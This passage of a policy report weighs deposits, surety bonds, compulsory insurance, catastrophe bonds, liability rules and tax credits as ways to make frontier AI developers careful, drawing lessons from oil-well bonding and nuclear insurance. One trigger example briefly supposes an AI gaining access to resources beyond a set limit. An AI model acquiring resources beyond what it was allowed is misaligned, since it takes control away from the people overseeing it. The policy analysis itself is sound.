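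Texas also relied on private insurers to assess drillers. They based each driller's premium on its finances and safety record, so a careless company with few assets had to pay more or leave. A flat cash deposit of $500 million would cost careful and careless AI developers the same until the refund test determined who got the money back.

### Bonds that were too small

The requirement worked in Texas even though the bonds did not cover the cost of plugging wells. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* reports that a company bonding its wells individually posts $2 per foot of depth, while the state regulator estimated that plugging cost an average of about $16 per foot in 2024. A small bond can evidently drive out the weakest companies, but the public still pays most of the plugging cost when one of the others fails. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that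 bonds fell short of the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of the 13 states studied. Because costs varied a good deal, it recommended setting bonds according to depth, location and distance from groundwater.

The federal government did worse. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Reform Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* notes that the bond amounts for federal land had stayed the same for 60 years before the 2024 reform. A company could cover all its wells on one lease with a $10,000 bond, all those in a state with a $25,000 bond, or all those in the country with a $150,000 bond. In 2019, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the average bond was $2,122 per well, while clean-up cost between $20,000 and $145,000. The bonds for 99.5 per cent of wells would not have covered even the lower amount. Using that average, Public Citizen, a campaign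 group, estimated the total shortfall on about 89,000 federal wells at between $2.9 billion and $17.7 billion.

Inflation explains only part of the gap. A blanket bond costs the same however many wells it covers, so once a company has paid it, adding another well doesn't increase the amount the company could forfeit. The average nationwide bond covered 295 wells, or $671 per well, according to Bureau of Land Management figures cited by Taxpayers for Common Sense. An AI deposit would have the same problem if a developer paid it once and used it for every later model.

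In April 2024, the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, raised the minimum statewide bond from $25,000 to $500,000. Companies with existing bonds had until June 2026 to comply, but the bureau later extended the deadline to 22 June 2027 (*BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*). In June 2026, it proposed returning to the old minimums (*Oil and Gas Leasing*, 2026), and public comment closed on 24 August. If the proposal becomes final before the deadline, many companies will never have posted the higher amount. Groom (2026), in *US proposes to slash costs for energy drillers on federal lands*, cites an estimate of about $20,000 to plug a single well, so a $25,000 statewide bond would pay to plug only one.

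The bureau acknowledged small operators' concerns about the higher bonds, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the federal government. The Texas results suggest why small operators would object, since the companies that left were small. Companies pay for a higher bond immediately and can organise against it, while taxpayers benefit years later. An AI deposit would face similar pressure from richer companies, so a legislature might do better to write a formula into the law than a fixed sum that officials can leave unchanged for decades.

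### Companies that passed on the duty

A company can also avoid plugging a well by selling it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that wells with low revenue were especially likely to be transferred, and to go to companies with lower revenue. The wells produced similar amounts in later years, but the new owners were less likely to plug them. The difference was 5 percentage points, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks to smaller, undercapitalized* (2026). It describes hundreds of thousands of transfers in four states between 1992 and 2023. A typical well was transferred every 13 years.

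This pattern is the reverse of what happened in Texas in 2002, when a new requirement pushed wells towards stronger companies. Some buyers may run old wells more cheaply, so not every sale is an attempt to avoid cleanup costs. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* follows Remnant, a company that arrived in New Mexico's oil fields in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy protection within four years. Its leaders shuffled assets and liabilities between companies they managed, and 401 wells remain.

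A developer could do much the same by moving an ageing model, along with the duty to guard its weights, into a subsidiary with little money. A developer that sells a model should therefore not get its deposit back until the buyer has put up an equal amount.

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

American coal companies have had to post bonds for restoring their mines since Congress passed a surface mining law in 1977. The law let regulators accept a "self-bond", the company's own promise to pay with no money set aside, if the company passed a test of its financial strength. Alpha Natural Resources filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016, all with large self-bonds outstanding.

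The financial test was based on past accounts, which lagged behind the fall in coal prices. Regulators could have ordered the companies to replace the promises with real security or stop mining, but closing the mines would have cut off the income that was supposed to pay for restoring them, so the regulators negotiated. All three companies survived bankruptcy and largely replaced their self-bonds with other security. The public avoided the worst outcome mainly because the mines were still worth running.

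A self-bond fails because it loses its value just when the regulator needs it. A frontier developer's shares would have the same defect if pledged as security, since their price would fall on news of a serious failure. A guarantee from a parent company whose wealth depends on the same model would also have this defect. Cash, government bonds or a guarantee from an unconnected surety would hold their value much better.

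### Western Australia's pooled fund

Western Australia's government complained that bonds tied up too much of miners' money while still covering only part of the cost of restoration. In 2013, it began replacing most of them with a Mining Rehabilitation Fund, which became compulsory in 2014. Each mine operator pays a yearly levy of 1 per cent of the estimated cost of restoring its site. The state can draw on the fund when an operator fails, and it uses the interest to repair mines abandoned long ago. It can still demand a bond from an operator it considers risky.

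For a mine with a restoration cost of $100 million, the levy is $1 million a year. A bond for the full amount would cost $4 million a year to carry, at the 4 percentage points assumed for the AI developer. Unlike a bond, the levy is not refundable, so the operator has no large sum to recover at the end. It can reduce the levy by restoring land as it goes, which lowers the estimated restoration cost. If it failed, the other contributors would bear most of the cost.

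Pooling works when there are many mines and only a few fail in any year. A fund for frontier AI would have only a handful of contributors, and one disaster could cost many times what the fund holds. The fund could still sensibly pay for small, frequent costs, such as investigating incidents, but it would not replace the incentive that a deposit creates.

### How a model differs from a mine

A bond for a well rests on facts about wells that are easy to overlook, because everyone in the industry takes them for granted.

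| Condition | Mine or well | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Can an inspector see whether the company did its duty? | Usually, by visiting the site | Partly: tests can miss dangerous abilities, and nobody may notice a stolen copy |
| Can anyone trace the harm? | Often, since each site has a licensed operator | Often not, if criminals used several models or a modified copy |
| Can anyone estimate the cost? | Yes, within a wide range | There is no agreed figure for serious harm |
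| Does the duty end? | Yes, when the company has plugged the well or restored the land | Not clearly, since stolen or published weights can stay in use indefinitely |
| Can the forfeited money repair the damage? | Yes, it pays a contractor | Rarely: it cannot recall weights or undo an epidemic |

The contrast isn't perfect, because groundwater contamination is also hard to trace. Boomhower could count only officially confirmed cases, so his estimate of the risk is a lower bound. Federal clean-up costs varied sevenfold from well to well. Bonds have remained in use despite this uncertainty because they secure the limited task of plugging the well and leave most of the wider damage to other laws.

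An AI deposit could copy that by tying the refund mainly to conduct. The developer would have to run the agreed tests, keep the weights on approved computers and report incidents within a set number of days. Each duty can have an end date, even though the danger has none. The deposit would then serve the same purpose as a drilling bond, and the law would need another way to deal with catastrophic harm.

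A bond that equals the cost of plugging a well protects the public even if it has no effect on the company's behaviour, because the state can hire someone else to do the work. A forfeited AI deposit could not pay to repair the damage, so it would mostly be a penalty. Its size should therefore depend on how much it changes the developer's conduct, not on the cost of clean-up.

A mining company also faces its cleanup bill at the end, when the site earns little and the company is tempted to abandon it. A frontier developer is more likely to be tempted to forfeit its deposit at the start, when being first can be worth more, so experience with abandoned wells offers little guidance about that temptation.

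Researchers would also struggle to repeat the Texas study with frontier AI developers. Boomhower could compare thousands of companies, and the requirement's start date varied by month for reasons unrelated to their conduct. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so even a carefully staggered introduction of deposits would allow only a rough comparison. A regulator would learn more by recording the same details for every training run from the start, before any deposit is due: how much the developer spent on testing, which faults evaluators found, and how long it took to fix them.

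## Choosing between a deposit, insurance, a catastrophe bond and a tax credit

A government that wants a developer to have $500 million at stake can take a cash deposit, accept a bank's or insurer's promise to pay, or have investors put up the money through a catastrophe bond. It can also use a tax credit to encourage safety spending directly. The choice determines who loses money after a failure, who checks on the developer beforehand, and how much reason the developer still has to be careful.

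### Cash, letters of credit and surety bonds

With a cash deposit, the regulator and its evaluators have to do all the checking, because the bank that runs the account has nothing to lose. In the running example, tying up the cash costs the developer $20 million a year.

A letter of credit is a bank's written promise to pay a stated sum on demand. If the developer forfeits, the regulator sends the bank the documents listed in the letter, such as a signed notice of forfeiture. The bank pays even if the developer disputes the decision, and then recovers the money from the developer. At an assumed fee of 1 per cent a year, the letter would cost $5 million a year, a quarter of the cost of cash. The developer would save less if the bank wanted collateral or cut its other lending to the company.

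A surety bond works similarly, but the third party is usually an insurance company, which often has the right to investigate the claim before it pays. The regulator may therefore wait longer for the money. A law can avoid this delay by accepting only bonds payable on demand.

A solvent developer has the same incentive under all three arrangements, because a forfeiture leaves it $500 million poorer. If it goes bankrupt, the bank or surety bears the loss, so both have a reason to check the developer in advance, though they will mostly check its finances. Suppose the developer has a 10 per cent chance of forfeiting and, independently, a 2 per cent chance of being unable to repay. The surety's expected loss is 0.1 × 0.02 × $500 million, or $1 million. Halving the chance of forfeiture would save it $500,000, which might not pay for a serious evaluation of a frontier model. If heavy borrowing raised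 the chance of being unable to repay to 50 per cent, the expected loss would be $25 million, and the surety would care much more about safety.

Promises from banks and sureties expire, often after a year, while the refund decision may come several years after the training run. The regulator needs the right to draw the full amount if the developer has not renewed or replaced the promise a month before it lapses. It should also refuse a promise from a bank that has lent heavily against the developer's data centres, since the bank and the developer could be in financial trouble at the same time.

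### The American nuclear insurance scheme

Unlike an insurer, a surety expects the developer to repay any claim it pays. Kierans and colleagues consider civilian nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries they examine. American law has required nuclear operators to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that before the Price-Anderson Act, electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, which nobody was offering. The Act limited the companies' liability and required them to carry insurance, and insurers pooled their capacity to supply it. That pool is now called American Nuclear Insurers.

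According to *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the owner of a US nuclear plant buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident's damage exceeds that, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute up to $158 million per reactor, whichever plant was at fault. With 95 reactors, this can raise about $15 billion. If a court finds that more is needed, the NRC can collect another 5 per cent, or $7.9 million per reactor, which brings the total, including the private insurance, to about $16.3 billion. Beyond that, Congress has to decide whether to provide further relief.

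Victims might wait more than six years for some of this money, because owners contribute at most $24.7 million per reactor per year towards the full $158 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

American Nuclear Insurers does much of the checking of nuclear plants. According to Trout, it employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adds a surcharge to the premiums of plants that do badly. The surcharges correlate with the regulator's reports. Plant owners must contribute to the cost of each other's accidents, so they also have a reason to care about safety at plants they do not own.

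However, the scheme is untested by a catastrophe. According to the Congressional Research Service, no American accident has caused public damage above the first $500 million, so the owners have never had to pay for one another. Their incentive is also limited because their payments are capped. The industry would pay about a sixth of the cost of a $100 billion accident.

European countries rely more on public money. Under the Paris Convention, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes it, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the country concerned at least €500 million, and the member states together at least €300 million. Governments therefore supply more than half of the €1.5 billion minimum.

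### Applying the nuclear model to AI

Trout drew on this precedent in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He argues that for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, an AI developer's liability should be strict, capped and exclusive (victims could not sue anyone else). In his 2025 article, he examines which kind of compulsory insurance would make developers safer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer, although he states that it did not fund the research.

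He first describes a law he thinks would achieve little. It would make many companies insure against a wide range of everyday harms, with policies of about $100 million. Insurers would compete for customers and mostly wait to learn the right price from claims. They would exclude attacks on infrastructure and mass-casualty weapons, as existing policies almost certainly do. The richest developers would buy their cover from "captives", insurers that they own and that insure nobody else. Like a coal company's self-bond, a captive is weak because the company is still guaranteeing itself.

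Trout's preferred law would apply only to the few frontier developers. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer that it did not own. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover at 6 to 10 per cent of the limit per year, but that cover much above $500 million would be unavailable. The average premium for a site with one nuclear reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC, or 0.22 per cent of the site's $500 million limit. At the rates Trout expects, an AI developer would pay roughly 27 to 45 times as much per dollar of cover.

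Since insurers would not supply $2 billion voluntarily, Trout wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers refused, the government would threaten to make the insurance industry form a pool, as it did for nuclear power. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, return surpluses to them and fund safety research they would all use. With five equal members, though, a single $2 billion claim would cost each of them $400 million. Each would also have to let a body partly owned by its rivals inspect its most secret work.

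Insurance can make a developer less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. If a developer has $2 billion of cover at a fixed premium, the first $2 billion of damage costs it nothing. Insurers can respond by making customers bear part of each loss, inspecting them, or refusing to cover those that skip a precaution. A safety deposit would also help, because the developer would forfeit its own $500 million if it missed a condition, whether or not the insurer paid victims. The law would have to forbid developers from insuring the deposit, or the insurer would bear that loss too.

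The liability rule also affects an insurer's incentives. Under negligence, courts usually compare a company's conduct with industry practice. A monopoly insurer may therefore want industry standards to stay low, since higher ones would make more of its customers liable. Trout thinks strict liability suits compulsory insurance better, because the insurer pays for all covered accidents and can save money only by preventing them. Even under strict liability, insurers and victims may disagree about what counts as an AI incident, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* points out.

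### Bonds that put investors' money at risk

Insurers have sold catastrophe bonds since the 1990s to pass on losses from hurricanes and earthquakes. Two proposals adapt them to AI.

The AI risk bond is meant for current systems. Each developer decides what its own bond covers by defining a harmful event in advance, such as its model confidently giving false answers for a sustained period in a setting where accuracy matters. An accredited auditor rates how well the developer manages its risks. Investors then buy the bond, and their money goes into escrow, an account that neither side controls. If the event happens, the money is used to compensate the victims. Otherwise, the investors get it back with a return.

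A simple model shows how the auditor's rating is supposed to affect the developer. Suppose each investor has one dollar. A safe investment returns r dollars, while the risk bond returns R dollars if the event does not happen and nothing if it does. Investors think the event has probability p, and a measures how much they dislike risk. They value a final sum w at 1 − e^(−aw), so they will hold both investments only if

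(1 − p) · (1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

Solving for the return that the developer must offer gives

R = −(1/a) · ln[(e^(−ar) − p) / (1 − p)]

With invented values of r = 1.04 and a = 1, investors who put the chance of the event at 1 per cent require a return of 5.9 per cent. At 2 per cent they require 7.8 per cent, and at 5 per cent they require 14.1 per cent. A developer with a $500 million bond would save about $32 million a year by convincing investors that the chance was 2 per cent instead of 5. If investors thought the chance was above 35 per cent, they would not buy the bond at any return.

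In this model, investors also accept a lower return when they understand the system better, because they see less chance of an extremely bad outcome. Disclosure in the model narrows the range of outcomes without changing the average. Real disclosure can reveal bad news, so a developer with something to hide could still prefer secrecy.

A more serious weakness is that developers choose the payout event. The design relies on investors to demand a higher return when the definition is too narrow. But investors should accept a lower return for an event that will almost never happen, because they lose money only if it does. In the formula, too, a smaller p reduces R. Investors might charge more for a vague definition, but they have no reason to object to a narrow one. The victims have a reason to object but take no part in the sale, so a regulator would probably have to define the events.

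The catastrophe bond proposed in AI Frontiers covers larger disasters. The developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells the bonds and keeps the investors' money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium. Part of the coupon depends on a proposed Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of the developer's safety practices that could draw on the work of testers such as METR. If a defined disaster occurs, the entity releases some or all of the investors' money.

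The proposal considers three ways to decide when the bond pays. It could pay when a court awards damages, which would be accurate but slow. It could pay after a measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to resources above a set limit, but it is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. Or it could pay when AI losses across the industry pass a set amount. That avoids arguments over which company was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of losses caused by careless ones. The proposal suggests a combination in which a technical failure would move the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability would release it.

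AI Frontiers estimates the coupon on a catastrophe bond by assuming that investors would lose 2 per cent of their money in an average year. It adds four to six times that amount to compensate them for an unfamiliar risk, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14 per cent. On a $500 million bond, the developer would pay $50 million to $70 million a year in non-refundable coupons. Tying up a deposit of the same size would cost it $20 million a year.

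A deposit puts the developer's own money at risk, whereas a catastrophe bond influences the developer only through the coupon, so the incentive depends on how accurately the coupon reflects the developer's conduct. Suppose investors in a $500 million bond want five times the expected loss as compensation, on top of the expected loss itself. Cutting that loss by one percentage point then lowers the coupon by six points, or $30 million a year, which could be a strong incentive. But if the index registers only a fifth of the real improvement, the developer saves just $6 million. If every developer gets the same score, extra safety saves nothing on the coupon, and the bond makes developers less careful because it pays for damage they might otherwise have to cover.

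### Can investors and insurers price the risk?

The 2 per cent figure is a guess, as the AI Frontiers article more or less acknowledges. Trout examined how insurers had handled four other kinds of rare disaster and found mixed results.

Insurers' risk estimates were most accurate for nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report had estimated once in every 20,000 years. A 1992 analysis of actual events showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

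Insurers also coped well with large cyberattacks. The 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost them about $60 million and $3 billion respectively, but the industry still paid out only 32.4 per cent of its premiums that year. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily.

Insurers did worst with terrorism. Before September 2001, American commercial policies typically covered it at no extra charge. The 11 September attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold.

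Trout concludes that insurers can price dangers they have thought of, even with little data, but not those that nobody has considered. Investors could probably estimate the risk of a cyberattack on a power grid roughly, since people already worry about it. But insurers used exclusions and payment limits to keep many of the worst cases out of their cyber and nuclear policies, so their profits don't show that they can price the most extreme losses. Nuclear insurers also had years to study plants that changed slowly, whereas an AI developer may replace its leading model within months.

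Pricing a catastrophe bond also requires distinguishing one developer's risk from another's, which is harder than pricing the risk of the industry as a whole. Trout's evidence on cyber insurance mostly concerns total losses, not whether insurers charged each customer the right amount. He expects AI insurers to rely on crude measures such as the size of a company's operations. Premiums based on these measures would discourage a developer from growing without rewarding it for being careful.

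AI Frontiers notes that an AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to fall just as catastrophe bondholders lost their money. Hurricanes do not usually create this problem for investors. Some investors might offset the risk by betting against technology shares, but others would want a higher coupon or would not buy the bond.

According to the article, a lack of buyers for the bonds at plausible prices would suggest that the danger is greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that investors could not judge the danger. If the law made the bonds a condition of training, a shortage of buyers could halt every frontier run without any new evidence that the models were unsafe.

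The early market would be small. The AI Frontiers article describes one in which five developers might each pay $10 million a year, which would support $350 million to $500 million of cover for the whole group. Trout expects conventional insurers to withdraw at close to that amount. This cover would be at most a thousandth of the damage in the $500 billion disaster used earlier, and even the article's longer-term hope of $5 billion would be only a hundredth.

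### Making developers liable for catastrophes

Under strict liability, nobody has to predict the damage, because a court measures it afterwards. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a model bill for American states, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with dangerous technology. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year.

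The bill's suggested threshold for a frontier developer is 10²⁶ FLOP. If one frontier developer builds on another's model, a victim can recover the full damages from either, and the companies can divide the cost between themselves. A developer that publishes a model's weights stays liable for five years for any catastrophe it could reasonably have foreseen. Ordinary customers, cloud providers and universities are exempt.

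The bill does not require a developer to prove that it could pay, whether through insurance, a bond or a minimum level of assets. In the earlier example of a judgment-proof developer, at least $450 billion of damage would still go unpaid unless another developer had contributed to the same model. The bill exempts passive investors, however rich they are, but it does cover a parent company that manages the development day to day. A group therefore could not escape liability simply by putting the training run in a poor subsidiary.

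*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's own summary, describes the possible harm as more than an insurer could absorb. Full cover may therefore be impossible, but the bill could still require as much as insurers would provide, which would at least pay some of the victims. The state's attorney general could also seek civil penalties, but except in infrastructure cases these are capped at $5 million per violation, or 0.25 per cent of the cost of a $2 billion training run. A deposit would add a much larger penalty for carelessness that had not yet harmed anyone.

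The developer's competitors could pay the rest, as Friedman (2025) proposed in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. A competitor responsible for 20 per cent of the unpaid $450 billion would owe $90 billion, so it would have a strong reason to watch the other developers and share safety tools with them. The nuclear scheme's second layer is similar, but it caps each owner's contribution.

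Friedman would base each developer's share on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, the number of parameters and revenue from AI products. These are easy to check but mainly reflect size, so a developer that doubled its safety testing would owe just as much as before. If a government also required deposits, it could adjust the shares using each developer's record of refunds and forfeitures.

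To limit moral hazard, rivals would normally pay only after the responsible company had run out of money. Friedman worries that a bankruptcy might pass valuable staff and technology to a less careful owner, so he also considers earlier payments that the company would have to repay. The arrangement depends on courts finding developers liable, which the model bill would make easier, and on the rivals staying solvent. A disaster that ruined one developer could sharply reduce the value of the others.

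A fine-insured bounty is meant to make violations harder to hide. In the version that the advocacy site Extinction Bounties proposes, the law would impose enormous fines for developing unsafe AI, and the first person to expose a violation would collect the fine. AI companies would have to insure against the fines, so their insurers would have a reason to audit them.

A bounty would make a failure more likely to lead to a penalty, which, as in the earlier model, increases safety spending without a larger deposit. However, the site's proposal would leave the definition of unsafe AI somewhat vague and make the fine as large as the possible harm. This is a serious flaw because no insurer could estimate its exposure to a vague offence or pay a fine as large as the cost of human extinction.

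A deposit scheme could use the idea on a smaller scale. For example, it could pay 5 per cent of the forfeited deposit, or $25 million, to an employee who gave the first solid evidence that the developer had broken a condition. The conditions would have to be precise, and someone with no share in the money should assess the evidence. Even so, staff might become reluctant to put safety worries in writing if a colleague could be paid for reporting them.

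### Paying for safety research directly

A deposit rewards a developer for making one model pass its refund test. It doesn't reward research that might take ten years or mainly help competitors. Governments can pay for that research through a tax credit.

In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel propose tax credits for safety research, tax credits for customers who buy safe AI, rising tax penalties for companies that break the rules, and public research funded by those penalties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* gives more detail on the research credit. A company would get back 25 per cent of its qualifying investment if it spent more than in the previous year. It would have to publish its findings, with some exceptions for security, and maintain a public safety policy.

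A tax credit can strengthen a deposit by reducing the cost of safety work. If all of that work qualified, an extra dollar spent on it would cost the developer 75 cents. In the earlier example, with a $500 million deposit and perfect detection, the developer would spend about $49 million on safety instead of $35 million, and the chance of failure would fall from 10 to 7.5 per cent. The government would pay about $12 million of the $49 million. If the evaluator caught only half of the failures, the developer would spend $14 million instead of nothing.

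The comparison with the previous year needs more thought. A developer that raises its safety research budget from $200 million to $300 million and keeps it there would qualify in the first year but not in the second, because its spending has stopped rising. A company that alternated between the two amounts would qualify every other year. Comparing spending with a fixed period before the law would avoid this problem.

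The credit would also cover work on bias, data privacy and collaboration between people and AI. This work may be worth supporting, but it would do little to prevent a catastrophe. A company could rename existing projects to qualify, and the tax authority would need technical help to identify them. A credit is worth little to a developer that makes no profit, unless the government pays it out in cash.

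Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* that a tax on training runs should rise faster than the scale of the run. If it rose with the square of the computing power, for example, a run ten times as large would be taxed a hundred times as much. He prefers this to a tax on each request to a finished model, because that could encourage companies to build the most powerful model possible so that every request was worth the tax. A training tax would push them towards smaller models, and it should be easier to enforce because large runs are easier to find than individual uses of a model.

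A training tax, like any fee, doesn't reward care during the run. But if a government mainly wants fewer or smaller runs, a tax is simpler than a deposit because it needs no refund test.

Governments could also require a minimum amount of safety research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests that developers eventually devote at least 25 per cent of their computing power to safety research and 70 per cent to serving outside customers. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. The safety requirement would start at about 5 per cent and rise if it seemed to work.

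Safety research and capability research often overlap, so a regulator would struggle to tell whether a developer was passing off one as the other. The AI Futures Project would therefore make developers publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share to improve its products would pay for all the computing, while its competitors got the benefits for free. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

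The publication rule might lead researchers to avoid experiments that would reveal the design of the company's best models, even when those experiments were the most useful. The requirement also doesn't ensure that the research is good, but it would provide far more research than the other measures. If a developer used $10 billion of computing in a year, the 25 per cent share would be worth $2.5 billion, compared with $35 million of extra safety work in the deposit example.

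The table assumes that a regulator can enforce each rule. A government that wanted to compensate victims or fund long-term research would need an instrument besides a deposit.

| Instrument | Compensation for victims | Deterrence of carelessness | Information about risk | More safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | Little | Strong, if the refund test is reliable | Test results for each model | Only work that helps to pass the test |
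| Letter of credit or surety bond | Little | As for cash, while the developer is solvent | Mostly about its finances | As for cash |
| Compulsory insurance | Good, up to the policy limit | Depends on inspections and premiums | Good, if insurers inspect | Some, especially from a mutual |
| AI risk bond | Fast, for events the bond defines | Weak, if developers choose easy definitions | A market price and audit ratings | Little |
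| AI catastrophe bond | Fast or slow, depending on the trigger | Depends on the accuracy of the index | A market price and safety scores | Little |
| Strict liability | Up to what the developer owns | Strong, until damage exceeds its wealth | Some, through lawsuits | Some |
| Shared residual liability | Up to what the industry owns | Rivals have a reason to intervene | Some, through rivals' monitoring | Encourages shared safety tools |
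| Fine-insured bounty | None | Strong, if the offence is clear | Exposes hidden violations | Little |
| Safety tax credit | None | Weak alone, but adds to a deposit | Published research | Good, if companies do not relabel old work |
| Training-run tax | None, unless the revenue pays for it | Reduces the size of runs, not carelessness | Shows who is training | None, unless the revenue pays for it |
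| Required share of computing | None | Little | Published code and results | Largest amount, but uncertain quality |

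## Deciding who must pay and how much

A government that requires deposits has to decide which training runs need one and how large it should be. Regulators need a test they can apply before a run starts, because a deposit collected only after training can no longer affect how the developer trains.

### Choosing the trigger

The obvious trigger for requiring a deposit is a compute threshold, which a regulator can apply in advance. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the case against relying on one. Its main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Supporters of the bill mostly defended the number as a rough way to capture the next generation of models, and no research had found that models of that size were especially likely to be dangerous. Shortly after the governor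 vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

Dozens or hundreds of small models can also work on a task together while each stays under the computing limit. It is also debatable whether to count work repeated after a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, or the computing used to produce artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulators could answer such questions, but they warn that companies might then arrange their training to stay just under the limit.

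They also expected the most powerful models to exceed any threshold drawn in 2025. The largest runs are now near 10²⁷ FLOP, so a threshold of 10²⁶ covers the frontier, but it will also cover more of the less powerful models as computing gets cheaper. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would let a Commerce Department official raise its 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. Raising the threshold would account for cheaper chips, but better algorithms might let a developer build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, so a deposit law should allow changes in both directions.

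A capability test would base the deposit requirement directly on dangerous abilities, for instance by requiring a deposit for any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. But no regulator could apply the test before the run, and a model's abilities are hard to establish even during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brings regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one. Anthropic (2026) suggests in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments, that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models take less computing to train. A deposit scheme could apply such a threshold to the developer's previous model and require a larger deposit for the next run if that model came close to it. An independent evaluator would have to do the testing, because the developer would still have a reason not to look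 for dangerous abilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. They compare AI with banking, where regulators supervise the whole firm because a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Some risks from AI don't come from any particular model. For example, a developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security. Companies also change more slowly than models, so the law would need fewer updates.

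But a company test cannot determine when a deposit is due, because research spending goes on all year. It can also miss a new company. The table compares three proposed tests by applying each to a start-up with no revenue that is beginning a $2 billion training run.

| Proposal | Computing power | Size of the company | Does it include the start-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | No test | More than $1 billion of AI research spending last year, or planned for this year | Yes |
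| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than $500 million a year of AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year of AI research spending | Yes, once it spends enough |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | No |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the start-up would still have to publish a report on its model, but it would not need the yearly audit or registration required of large developers. That exemption would suit a deposit law poorly, because a company with no income and one expensive model may well be unable to pay damages. The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation towards the $1 billion limit, so a company just below the limit could stay there by cutting work that the law is meant to encourage. A deposit law should therefore exclude safety spending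 from the total.

The tests work better in combination. The deposit could be due when a company plans a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the refund could depend on the whole company's conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a mixed design of this kind. Adding a spending test would cover companies that reach the frontier with less computing.

### Four bases for the amount

Suppose the $2 billion run takes 10²⁷ FLOP, or $2 for every 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the developer has $5 billion of revenue a year. The rates in the next table are invented round numbers that a legislature might choose. The last three columns each change one fact and treat the whole cost of the run as computing cost. Deposits are in millions of dollars.

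| Basis | Rate | The $2 billion run | If computing costs half as much | If a better method needs half the FLOP | If the developer has no revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Cost of the run | 25% | 500 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Revenue | 1% of a year's revenue | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Expected harm from a failed run | 1% chance of a $500 billion disaster | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

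For the same run, the largest deposit is a hundred times the smallest. Assuming perfect detection and the safety-spending curve used earlier, the developer's extra spending would range from nothing under the revenue-based deposit to about $150 million under the harm-based one. A legislature could adjust the rates until all four bases gave a deposit of $500 million, but the deposits would differ again as soon as prices, methods or sales changed.

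A deposit set as a share of the training run's cost shrinks as computing gets cheaper, even though the model is no safer. If the price of computing halved, the deposit would fall to $250 million, the point below which it no longer increases safety spending. A deposit set as a fixed sum per FLOP would instead rise as a proportion of the run's cost, from half to all of it after the same price drop.

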